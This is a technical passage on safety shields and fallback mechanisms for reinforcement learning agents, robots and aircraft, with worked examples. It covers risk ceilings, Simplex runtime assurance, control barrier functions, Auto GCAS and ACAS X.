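The strongest assumption in that work is that the model is known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with a range estimated from samples. The filter then requires the expected next allowance to stay within the present one even for the worst values in the ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen level of confidence, the agent stays within the total limit.

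Suppose the robot's owner has watched only a little traffic on the first road and estimates the chance of a collision at between 0.05 and 0.15. In the worst case, cutting across requires an allowance of at least 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235, so a limit of 0.2 blocks it. With more data, the range might narrow to between 0.09 and 0.11, which would lower the requirement to 0.199, and the filter would permit the same action. In the researchers' experiments, agents also earned higher rewards as the number of samples grew. A shield built on single estimates rather than ranges sometimes failed to keep agents within the limit.

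*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not use a model. A neural network learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action, where a cost might be a penalty for each moment spent in a hazardous area. The agent carries an allowance for expected cost. If its choices would use too much of the allowance, the filter sometimes substitutes the action that seems safest, often enough to bring the average cost back down.

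The guarantee weakens as the estimates get less accurate. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the expected cost is at most the initial allowance plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a cost one step later relative to the same cost now. With γ = 0.99, a Δ of 0.1 raises the bound by 20. The experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so with that discount factor the errors would have to be far smaller than 0.1 for the bound to be useful.

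The paper proves that the method can approach the best possible reward only when actions have predictable outcomes. With random outcomes, the agent can't choose how to divide its allowance among the possible next states, because the method gives each state its own lowest cost plus the same remainder. In the two-room example, the agent would have an allowance of 0.5 in each room and could use each deadly door half the time. If the doors brought rewards of 10 and 1 before killing the agent, it would earn 2.75 on average. An agent that could save its whole allowance for the better door would earn 5.

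The experiments covered six tasks with simulated robots. In two, robots with legs had to run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit, and the PROSH agents stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two that involved driving in circles, the agents stayed below the cost limit after the first few steps. They had more trouble in the other two, which required reaching a goal among hazards. Their average cost there was mostly below the limit, but it varied enough between training runs to exceed it at times, and they earned less reward than some less safe methods.

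In the goal tasks, only a method called PPO-Saute was consistently safe, and it earned almost no reward. It also adds a budget to the state, but subtracts the costs the agent has actually incurred. This matters when a single action can exceed the budget. Suppose an action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.5. An expected-cost allowance lets the agent take the action half the time, but a budget for actual costs rules it out, because any run that included it would exceed the limit. PPO-Saute's strictness did not always reduce its reward, since in one of the two running tasks it stayed within the limit and earned the most.

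### Limits within limits

A total limit restricts how often harm occurs, but it lets the agent concentrate its risk in a few situations. An agent in the two rooms can be within its limit of 0.5 and still face certain death in one of them. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this with nested requirements. In its example, the agent must, with probability at least 0.9, never enter a state from which its own policy has less than a 0.6 chance of staying safe forever. The paper suggests that a human might need to take over in such a state.

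This requirement caps the risk in any one situation at 0.4 and lets at most 10% of runs exceed that cap. It is stricter than a total limit of 0.1. A run that ends in harm counts towards the 10%, because it has entered a state with no chance of staying safe, and a run that exceeds the cap without ending in harm counts too.

To enforce both parts of the requirement, the filter keeps two numbers in the state, one for the probability of staying safe and one for the probability of never entering a dangerous state. The agent again declares the values for every possible next state, and the filter checks that their averages are consistent with the current numbers. The researchers prove that, with a known model, the agent meets the requirement throughout training, and that the best policy the filter allows is the best of all policies that meet the requirement.

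The experiments trained agents on four simulated tasks, including a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states, with the outer probability set to 0.5 and then to 0.9. They measured only reward and relied on the proof for safety. Because they tested no other method on these tasks, the results show that agents can learn under nested limits, but not how much reward agents lose because of the filter.

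## What to do when no action is below the ceiling

A fixed ceiling blocks every action when the lowest available risk, m, is above c, as it is for the delivery robot in front of the reversing truck. An agent can get into this position without breaking the rule, because an action that passes the filter may still lead to a state where no action passes, or towards a danger beyond the filter's horizon.

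A filter can reject every action even when the agent is in no danger. A filter with little data may rate every action as too risky because it uses worst-case estimates, and one that checks several rules at once may reject every action because each breaks at least one rule.

### Stopping, waiting and asking

The simplest fallback is to end the task and leave the work unfinished. This suits a cleaning robot in an empty room. But an aircraft in flight can't stop, and a database migration that halts halfway can leave a shop's customer records split between two systems, neither of which works.

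How safe it is for a self-driving car to stop can depend on its surroundings. When such a car can't continue safely, it typically slows down, pulls over or stops with its hazard lights on, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this assumes other road users can adapt to a slow or stationary vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop shouldn't be called "minimal risk" unless the car has examined its environment and calculated the risk. After a stop, *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk.

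Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that operators be able to halt and reverse an agent's actions, and to redirect the agent without ending its whole workflow. Few systems offer these controls, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of language model agents with lasting memory, found that undoing actions was the rarest capability it examined, especially for outside effects such as a payment or a deletion.

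An agent that waits can still act later, unlike one that ends the task. Waiting makes sense if the danger will pass or more information is coming. Könighofer and colleagues recommend their online filter only where the agent can wait, because the agent may reach a crossing before the filter has finished calculating. Waiting is dangerous when the threat is getting closer, and it can last for hours if the danger persists, as with traffic on a busy road.

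An agent can also ask a person, who may have information the filter lacks, such as that the truck driver has seen the robot. But asking is at least as risky as waiting, because the agent has to do something until the answer arrives, and two seconds before a collision there is no time to ask. The answer also helps only if the agent acts on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six language models by changing the user's instructions partway through web tasks. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions.

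These responses can be combined. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a robot four fallbacks in a fixed order: braking to a stop, backing up to the last state where a movement passed the filter, generating new candidate movements, and asking a human operator to take over. Generating new candidates can help because the filter examines only 8 or 16 movements at a time, so there may be a safe movement that the robot hasn't considered.

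The remaining responses let the agent continue but don't limit how dangerous the permitted action may be. The filter can permit only the safest available action, or it can permit every action that is nearly as safe. Könighofer and colleagues permit only the safest action when nothing meets an absolute threshold. This takes away the agent's choice and may stop its progress. Permitting nearly-as-safe actions too leaves some choice, which helps if one of several equally dangerous actions also gets the work done, but it adds some avoidable risk.

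### The argument for always passing something

The case for letting the safest action through, however risky it is, runs as follows:

1. Whatever the filter does, some action will happen.
2. If the filter blocks the safest action, the one that happens instead will be at least as risky.
3. So blocking the safest action can't lower the risk.
4. A filter should block an action only if that lowers the risk.
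5. So a filter should always pass the safest action.

The first premise is true of an aircraft, which keeps moving whatever its autopilot does, but it looks false for a software agent that can halt or a chatbot that can refuse to answer.

Suppose an agent has moved half of a shop's records to a new database. Finishing the job carries a 0.08 risk of losing data, and moving the records back carries a 0.03 risk. Both exceed the ceiling of 0.01, so the filter blocks them and the agent halts. But the shop is still taking orders, and leaving the records split carries a 0.3 risk. Halting is the most dangerous of the three options, and the filter defaults to it without calculating its risk.

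If the designer adds halting to the list of actions, the filter can compare all three and pick the safest, which is to move the records back. Before the agent moved the first record, halting would have had no risk, so the same comparison would have favoured it. The first premise is then true for software too, because halting counts as one of the things that can happen. But the conclusion is weaker, because the filter must always pass the safest option, which may be to halt, and needn't pass any of the agent's proposals.

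Halting in front of the truck has a risk of at least 0.4, the risk of waiting there. The risk may well be higher, because a robot that shuts down can't move at a later step, whereas a waiting robot still can.

The fourth premise can also be questioned. A block can be useful even if it doesn't make the present run safer, for instance by alerting engineers to a fault or ensuring that a person takes responsibility for a 40% risk. But a filter can raise an alarm and still pass the safest action. If there is time to consult someone, the designer can include consultation as another option with its own risk.

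When no action is below the ceiling, the argument supports allowing only the safest one. If waiting has a risk of 0.4 and going slowly has a risk of 0.5, blocking the slow option lowers the risk. A designer who wants to allow both needs another reason, such as risk estimates too rough to tell them apart.

### How a ceiling turns into a relative rule

If the fallback is the safest available action, a filter with a fixed ceiling passes an action when

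risk(a) ≤ the larger of c and m

The limit stays at c as long as some action meets it. Once m, the lowest risk among the available actions, rises above c, the limit rises with it, and the rule becomes a relative one with no margin. A filter with a 5% ceiling therefore guarantees that the robot will take no action above 5% unless every action is above 5%, which means the 5% limit does not hold in the most dangerous situations.

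A more generous fallback permits any action with a risk of at most m + κ, where m is the lowest available risk. This makes the limit jump when m rises above the ceiling c. With c = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 when m is 0.05, but 0.061 when m is 0.051. The agent may then take actions that were forbidden when its safest option was slightly less risky.

The bound on total risk over T actions is less fragile. With this fallback, it becomes

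total risk ≤ m(start) + T × the larger of c and κ

if the filter counts risk to the end of the run. This holds even if some runs include emergencies, because it is an average over all runs, including those in which no truck appears.

Some proofs assume that every state has an action below the ceiling, as does the main theorem in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The paper adds the κ fallback as a practical remedy for states without one, but the theorem doesn't cover those states. In one of the paper's four test environments, which was randomly generated, many actions had a considerable chance of leading to a trap. With small datasets, even the filtered agents scored slightly below zero on average in that environment, which in these tests meant that they sometimes reached unsafe states.

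### A filter that learns while the agent trains

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how often a filter may need its fallback. The filter starts with only a list of each action's possible outcomes and narrows its range for each outcome's probability as the agent trains. By default, it recalculates the worst-case risks every 1,000 training runs. Its ceiling is 0.05 and its fallback margin κ is 0.01.

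Before the first update, the ranges are so wide that almost every action looks too dangerous, and the filter relies mostly on its fallback. With the default method, the filter used the ceiling most of the time after one or two updates in four of the five test environments. In the aircraft environment, it needed more data to learn how a moving opponent behaves.

A strict filter can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that the filter is too strict. The researchers therefore had the agent ignore the filter 5% of the time during training and choose at random among all actions. When they limited these random choices to actions the filter allowed, agents in two environments failed to find more promising routes.

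The researchers trained agents 100 times for each setting and calculated how likely the final agent was to come to harm in a run. They also varied how often the filter updated.

| Environment | Update every 250 runs | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Ant passing a predator | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Ground with sinkholes | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
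| Choice of two roads | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spacecraft-like task near a gravity well | 0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

No update interval was best everywhere. Near the gravity well, frequent updates prevented all harm, but the agent's average reward was −2.32, compared with 12.92 for the least frequent updates. An unfiltered agent earned 30.35 there and crashed in 99.2% of runs. With a filter that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and crashed in 4.5% of runs.

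The aircraft results show a weakness of relative fallbacks when the risk estimates differ in quality. The agent visited profitable states more often, so the filter had narrower risk ranges for them and rated them safer than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a familiar action has a true risk of 0.10 and a worst-case estimate of 0.12, while an unfamiliar one has a true risk of 0.06 and a worst-case estimate of 0.30, and neither meets the ceiling. Because the fallback compares worst-case estimates, it permits the familiar action and blocks the safer one, which keeps the agent on the route it already knows.

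### Making sure that something always passes

A designer can try to keep the agent out of states where no action is permitted. Alshiekh and colleagues do this with a ceiling of zero, and a similar method works for positive ceilings. The designer marks every state that has no permitted action, removes any action that might lead to a marked state, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If the model is correct and the agent starts in an unmarked state, the agent always has a permitted action until the run ends.

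The drawback is that the filter treats a remote chance of an emergency like a certain one. The robot's shortcut through the loading bay has a risk of only 0.02, but with a ceiling of 0.05 the filter would still block it, because one time in twenty it leads to the truck, where no action is below the ceiling. If a truck could appear anywhere in the yard, however rarely, the filter might not let the robot start at all. Designers of aircraft and robots often use a narrower version, in which every permitted action must leave a verified backup manoeuvre available.

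*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check before deployment that a filter's rules can never contradict each other. The method treats a robot's sensor readings and recent history as an opponent's moves, and checks whether every move leaves at least one action that satisfies all the rules. If any move does not, the designers have to change the rules.

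This was tested on a wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. Some rules prevented collisions at the next step, and others stopped the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. Together, the rules could forbid every action. When the filter remembered 100 steps and sorted the possible actions into 3 groups, this happened in 336 of 500 test runs. With 30 groups, it happened in none of 500 runs, but the check proved that it was still possible.

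The check guarantees an action that satisfies the rules, but that action may still be unsafe. When Kim and colleagues cut off a trained robot's access to its distance sensors, it collided in 78% of runs. Adding a verified filter that could still read the sensors reduced this to about 1%, and the remaining collisions were with obstacles the sensors had missed.

### Combining a ceiling with a margin

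A filter can apply a ceiling and a relative margin in turn or together. The table shows which actions the delivery robot may take under several combinations, all with c = 0.05.

| Rule | Calm | Ordinary | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling alone | all three | wait, go slowly | none |
| Ceiling, with the safest action as fallback | all three | wait, go slowly | wait |
| Ceiling, with a fallback margin of κ = 0.1 | all three | wait, go slowly | wait, go slowly |
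| Ceiling and additive margin of ε = 0.01, both required | wait, go slowly | wait | none |
| Both required, with the safest action as fallback | wait, go slowly | wait | wait |

A fallback changes only the emergency column, but requiring both tests can change the others, because the limit becomes the smaller of c and m + ε. The margin then matters only when the lowest risk, m, is below c − ε. In that case, it rules out actions that are below the ceiling but more than ε riskier than the safest action. With ε = 0.05, this would never happen. With ε = 0.01, the margin keeps the robot from speeding through the calm yard, but also makes it wait in ordinary traffic.

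Safety engineers use a similar combination for workplaces and industrial plants. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most that any group of workers should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public. Below these limits, employers must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

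This duty resembles a margin, but it also counts what the safer option would cost. Suppose a collision costs $100 and waiting means losing a delivery worth $5. In the calm yard, waiting instead of going slowly reduces the risk by 0.001, which avoids only 10 cents of expected damage, so the robot may go. Going fast adds $1.90 in expected damage compared with going slowly, so if the time saved is worth 10 cents, the robot must go slowly. In ordinary traffic, waiting avoids $2 of expected damage at a cost of $5. That cost is two and a half times the benefit, and whether it is "grossly" more is a matter of judgement. An additive margin can't make any of these distinctions, because it uses only the risks.

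An absolute limit is most useful for deciding whether to start an activity, when staying out is still a safe option. A regulator can refuse to let a plant open, and the robot's owner can keep it out of a yard with too many trucks. Once a truck is reversing towards the robot, no option is below the limit, and the robot can only follow the duty to reduce the risk.

### Measuring availability

A filter that constantly stops the agent can have an excellent accident record, so a test must also measure availability. The most direct measure, used by Heck and colleagues, is the share of the agent's choices that the filter lets through. This share depends heavily on the agent. In their larger drone task, the zero-risk shield let through almost all of the cautious agent's choices but just 16% of those made by an agent trained only for reward.

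The share of choices that pass the filter also gives every choice the same weight. If a delivery robot makes 1,000 choices a day and the filter blocks only the 10 that would take it through the gate, 99% of its choices pass but it delivers nothing. If the filter instead blocks half its choices because they are too fast but permits slower ones, the robot may complete every delivery a little late.

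Counting completed tasks avoids this problem. When Kim and colleagues added a filter with only collision rules to the robot without distance sensors, collisions fell from 78% of runs to zero and successes rose from 22% to 40%. In the remaining 60%, the robot neither crashed nor arrived. The rules against going in circles raised successes to 47%, and replacing each blocked action with the closest permitted one raised them to 69%.

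Zhong and colleagues also recommend recording how often the robot uses each fallback. In their simulated tasks, a controller that chose at random among the movements its filter permitted had collisions in 7% of runs. A controller that ranked movements by predicted risk and progress but had no filter had collisions in 9%. But the random controller completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22% of runs.

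The time a filter spends in fallback shows how often its ceiling was not in force. Suppose a robot spends 2% of its time in fallback and has 9 of its 10 collisions then. Lowering the ceiling would do little to prevent those nine collisions unless it also kept the robot out of the situations that led to them. The owner would do better to improve the fallback or find out how the robot gets into those situations.

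## Aircraft and robots: keeping a safe fallback within reach

A fallback only helps if it starts in time, so a runtime assurance filter checks at every step whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. If it would not, the filter starts the fallback instead of allowing the action.

This arrangement lets engineers use controllers that they can't verify. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" when its odds are about one in a billion per flight hour, and that neural networks are often too complex to be rigorously proven safe. A backup that only has to brake or pull up is much simpler to verify, and engineers can change the main controller without verifying the backup again.

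### Switching to a backup in time

The Simplex architecture puts this idea into practice. Its main controller can be a pilot, a neural network or any other complex program. A simpler backup controller carries out a recovery manoeuvre, a monitor looks for danger, and a switch determines whose command reaches the vehicle. In one common version, each step goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
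2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup until the vehicle reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still away from traffic.
4. If the whole simulated path is safe, the switch passes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup takes control.

For example, a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Its backup is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops it in 40 metres. The monitor checks every half second, and the car covers 10 metres between checks. At 55 metres from the wall, the car may carry on, because at the next check it will be 45 metres away and could still stop. At 45 metres, carrying on would leave only 35 metres, so the switch applies the brakes and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

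A state is recoverable if the backup would keep the vehicle safe from there. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, so the backup is always available as a safe option. The switch passes an action only after the monitor confirms that the next state is recoverable. If the switch blocks the action, the backup takes over from the current state, which is already recoverable, and every later state on the backup's path is recoverable too.

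The Simplex filter applies a fixed ceiling of zero, but its monitor calculates risk as if the backup will make every later choice. If the backup is braking and the car could avoid the wall only by swerving, an ordinary zero ceiling would allow the action but the Simplex filter would block it. The advantage is that the monitor has to simulate only one manoeuvre instead of every possible sequence of choices. Designers can add backups so that the filter blocks fewer actions unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system with nine escape manoeuvres. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait to intervene until only one would still work.

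The backup doesn't have to succeed every time, because if it fails to find a safe path from the next state, the vehicle can follow the last safe path it found. A designer can therefore use a neural network to propose recovery paths, as long as a reliable monitor checks each one.

### When the model or the starting state is wrong

The proof assumes that the car brakes as the monitor predicts. On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s², so it would need 50 metres to stop. When the switch applies them 45 metres from the wall, the car hits it at about 6 m/s. The filter followed its rule, but it wrongly classified the state as recoverable.

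The proof also fails if the vehicle starts where no action is safe. If someone turns on the filter when the car is 30 metres from the wall, braking is still the best action, but the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second even on a dry road.

A designer can protect against model error by assuming the worst braking the car might have. The filter then brakes at 50 metres instead of 40, which is earlier than necessary on every dry day. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup that brings the vehicle back towards the recoverable states if a disturbance pushes it out of them.

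An aircraft may need several recovery functions, each for a different danger. ASTM International, a standards organisation, based its F3269 standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on the Simplex architecture. The standard allows several recovery functions under one switch. Two recoveries can require opposite manoeuvres. One system that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so an aircraft may enter a forbidden zone to avoid hitting the ground. Another searches for one manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it is more expensive and takes longer to develop.

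### Where a vehicle can remain safe

The third step of the Simplex procedure requires a safe state that the system can enter. A ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of other objects.

A self-driving car's usual backup is a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. This would fail the third step if the car could only stop in the fast lane of a motorway. A strict monitor would have to confirm that the car can always reach a hard shoulder or a parking place. If the car needs 300 metres to move over and stop, and the road ahead enters a two-kilometre tunnel without a shoulder, the monitor would have to stop the car before the tunnel. A designer who lets it drive through accepts a small risk of a breakdown inside, so the risk ceiling is no longer zero.

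Stopping is easier in a factory, but it interrupts production. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) studies a work cell in which a person, a robot arm and a spot welder share tasks. The researchers observe that frequent cautious shutdowns limit how well people and robots can work together, so their design matches the fallback to the danger. If the person and the arm use the workbench at the same time, the arm stops but stays powered. If the person enters the guarded area while the welder is active, the controller turns off the welder and adjusts the arm's speed to the person's distance. Work resumes after the person leaves.

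### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter can be abrupt because it switches between two controllers. A car might alternate between full acceleration and full braking near the boundary, which is unpleasant for passengers and can wear out its parts. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene more gradually.

The designer chooses a formula h for the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. In discrete time, an action passes if

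h(next state) ≥ α × h(present state)

where α lies between 0 and 1. The filter then carries out the permitted action closest to the one the main controller proposed.

Take a slow robot that can stop instantly, and let h be its distance from a wall. If it starts 10 metres away and α = 0.9, it may move 1 metre closer in the first step, then 0.9 metres, then 0.81. After k steps it is still at least 10 × 0.9ᵏ metres away, so it never reaches the wall. With α = 0 it could drive up to the wall in one step, and with α = 1 it could never get closer.

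A car can't stop instantly, so its margin has to account for speed. A suitable formula is

h = distance to the wall − braking distance

If the car has the same brakes and is 60 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second, h is 60 − 40 = 20 metres. If α is 0.8 and each step lasts half a second, the next margin must be at least 16 metres. Driving on at the same speed would leave a margin of 50 − 40 = 10 metres, so the filter blocks that action and brakes at about 2.9 m/s², a little over half strength. The Simplex filter would let the car drive on and then brake at full strength.

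The car has a permitted action whenever h is not negative. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant, which satisfies the rule for every α up to 1. This argument fails if the margin is plain distance to the wall, because a car 10 metres away at 20 metres per second would have a positive margin but no way to keep it positive.

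The barrier rule compares an action's result with the present state, whereas a relative margin compares the action with the other available actions. A new escape route therefore doesn't change which actions the barrier rule allows. The rule also tightens as danger grows, because the permitted loss of safety margin is (1 − α) × h, which shrinks to zero at the boundary. By contrast, a risk-ratio margin became looser in front of the reversing truck and let the delivery robot go fast.

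A barrier more closely resembles the safety-ratio margin, which lets the best chance of staying safe shrink by a fixed proportion at every step. The barrier lets a robot's distance from a wall shrink in the same way, but a robot that stays one centimetre from the wall still hasn't hit it. This advantage depends on the robot moving exactly as predicted.

### Adding random disturbances

Wind or uneven ground can push a robot out of the safe region its controller had kept it in. If the disturbances have no maximum size, one will eventually be large enough to do this. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) therefore bounds the probability of leaving the safe region within a set number of steps, K, by adapting results by the control theorist Harold Kushner.

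The probabilistic rule applies to the average over possible disturbances:

average of h(next state) ≥ α × h(present state)

If h never exceeds some maximum B, then

probability of leaving within K steps ≤ 1 − αᴷ × h(start) / B

The proof uses a quantity W, which after k steps equals B − αᴷ⁻ᵏ × h. Since h is at most B, W is never negative. By the barrier rule, W does not rise on average from step to step, so it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $10 and can't go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever exceeding $100. The robot leaves the safe region when h becomes negative, which makes W greater than B. The chance of this is at most the starting value of W divided by B, which gives the bound.

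For a robot that starts at the maximum margin, with α = 0.99, the bound is 9.6% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A safety ratio of 0.99 allows the same amounts of risk for an agent that starts with none, and the two formulas match if h/B replaces the best chance of staying safe. When disturbances are random, risk can therefore add up over a run with a barrier too. For a robot that starts at half the maximum margin, the bound is above 50% from the first step.

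The true probability of leaving may be far lower, because the bound uses only averages and would hold even if the robot faced rare but enormous gusts. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, obtain a different bound by also limiting the size of the disturbances. They assume that the margin never falls more than δ below its expected value in one step, and that its standard deviation is at most σ. With L = αᴷ × h(start) / δ and V = K × σ² / δ², the new bound is

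(V / (L + V))ᴸ⁺ⱽ × eᴸ

If the robot starts with a margin of 10 metres and δ is one metre, the bound over a hundred steps with α = 0.99 is 3% when σ is 10 centimetres and 27% when σ is 20 centimetres. At 50 centimetres it is 77%, which is worse than the 63% from the simpler formula. The new bound doesn't require a maximum value for h, so a designer can use distance without capping it. Cosner and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated two-legged robot walking past an obstacle, with 5,000 trials for each setting, and it weakened gradually as the disturbances grew.

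The average margin in the rule is easy to overestimate. A robot in the middle of a path two metres wide has a margin of one metre on either side. If the ground shifts it 30 centimetres left or right with equal probability, its average position is still the middle, but its average margin is 70 centimetres. A filter that calculates the margin at the average position would get one metre instead. The 2023 paper corrects for this and applies the method to a simulated four-legged robot on a narrow path.

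No choice of α helps if the disturbances are too strong for the controls. In an example from the 2024 paper, the controller picks a position on a line, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts it, and the system must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best position, 0, the chance of failure at each step is more than 30%.

### Paying a penalty to break the rule

A barrier filter uses an optimizer, a program that searches the permitted actions for the one closest to the proposal. If a gust has pushed the vehicle over the boundary or two barriers conflict, there may be no permitted action. The optimizer then returns an error, and a moving vehicle has no new command. Designers therefore often let the optimizer break the rule by some amount v, called slack, and make it minimize

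(distance from the proposed action)² + p × v²

where p sets how heavily the violation counts. Some action then always passes. If p is large and no action satisfies the rule, the optimizer picks one that violates the rule about as little as possible, which resembles permitting only the safest available action.

But the penalty can also lead the optimizer to break the rule when it doesn't have to. Suppose the slow robot's main controller always proposes moving three metres towards the wall. At a distance of 10 metres, with α = 0.9, the rule permits one metre. With p = 99, the optimizer chooses 1.02 metres, because the penalty for the slight violation is smaller than the benefit of moving closer to the proposal. At 10 centimetres from the wall, the rule permits one centimetre and the optimizer chooses four. The robot hits the wall on the third step from there.

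If the wall were only a line on the floor, the robot would cross it and settle 30 centimetres beyond. The filter still guarantees that the robot stays within a region, but that region is 30 centimetres larger than the designer intended. Control engineers call this kind of guarantee input-to-state safety, and Cosner and colleagues suggest using that theory to analyse slack. The designer could draw the line 30 centimetres in front of the wall, or raise p to 9,999, which shrinks the overshoot to about three millimetres. In this example, a penalty proportional to v instead of v² prevents the overshoot if its coefficient exceeds 6 per metre, because the optimizer then breaks the rule only when it has no alternative.

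Slack also weakens the probabilistic bound. For the earlier robot, which starts at a maximum margin of 10 metres with α = 0.99, allowing the average margin at each step to fall five centimetres short of the rule raises the 2023 theorem's ten-step bound from 9.6% to 14.3%. This calculation requires a limit on the shortfall, which a designer can't get from the penalty alone.

### Pulling up at the last moment

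The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is a Simplex filter with a human pilot as the main controller. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain in its digital map, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

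The system is designed to act late. Its designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can turn the system off. In a study of its development that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, leaving them with no protection.

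The designers needed to know how late the system had to activate to avoid being a nuisance to pilots. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they were no longer comfortable. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They did not consider any later activation a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

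In the May 2016 incident, the F-16 with the unconscious student fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft was at 12,500 feet when the instructor first told the student to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call, some 3,500 feet lower, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of those deaths and has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the count as 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The system reached the F-35 in 2019.

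Counts of saves leave out needless pull-ups, so they measure only one side of the trade-off. They also leave out the protection that the designers deliberately gave up by keeping the system off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a component it depends on has failed. If the system stayed on, a faulty navigation sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

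### Choosing the cheapest advisory

Collision avoidance systems on airliners advise the pilot instead of taking control. The older system, TCAS, follows fixed rules. It predicts where two aircraft will pass each other, chooses the direction, up or down, that gives more separation, and issues the mildest instruction that meets a minimum distance. In an example from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the minimum is 400 feet. Limiting the climb would not be enough, so TCAS tells the pilot to descend at 1,500 feet per minute instead of 2,500.

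Its successor, ACAS X, has no such threshold. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft as an MDP, with a large cost for a collision and small costs for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They computed the expected cost of each advisory in every situation and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system averages the table's values over the positions the other aircraft might be in and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

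This amounts to an additive margin on saying nothing. If a collision costs 1 and an advisory costs 0.01, and later advisories are left out of the sum, the system stays silent when

risk(no advisory) ≤ risk(best advisory) + 0.01

So ε is the cost of an advisory divided by the cost of a collision. A designer who can estimate both costs has a basis for choosing the margin, which designers of shields usually lack.

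Katz and colleagues show two consequences in a simplified model with three options. When a collision is seconds away and neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, the system issues no advisory. A fixed ceiling would rule out that choice, even though an advisory would achieve nothing. When two aircraft approach each other in level flight at nearly the same height, the system waits until it is clear which will pass above the other, because an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way.

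Engineers judge these systems by the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This is different from the risk-ratio margin. A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and fewer than one in ten ends in an actual collision. Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and 62 if both have it and both pilots follow its instructions.

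ACAS Xa is the version for large airliners. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic in Europe, compared it with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours (*European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report*, 2022). EUROCONTROL found that ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer when pilots followed its advice and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, similarly estimates about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions.

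A single fixed threshold could not easily have improved both figures, because raising it would have reduced the number of advisories but left more of the dangerous encounters without an advisory. But ACAS X also uses better predictions than TCAS, so the gain doesn't come from the cost-based rule alone.

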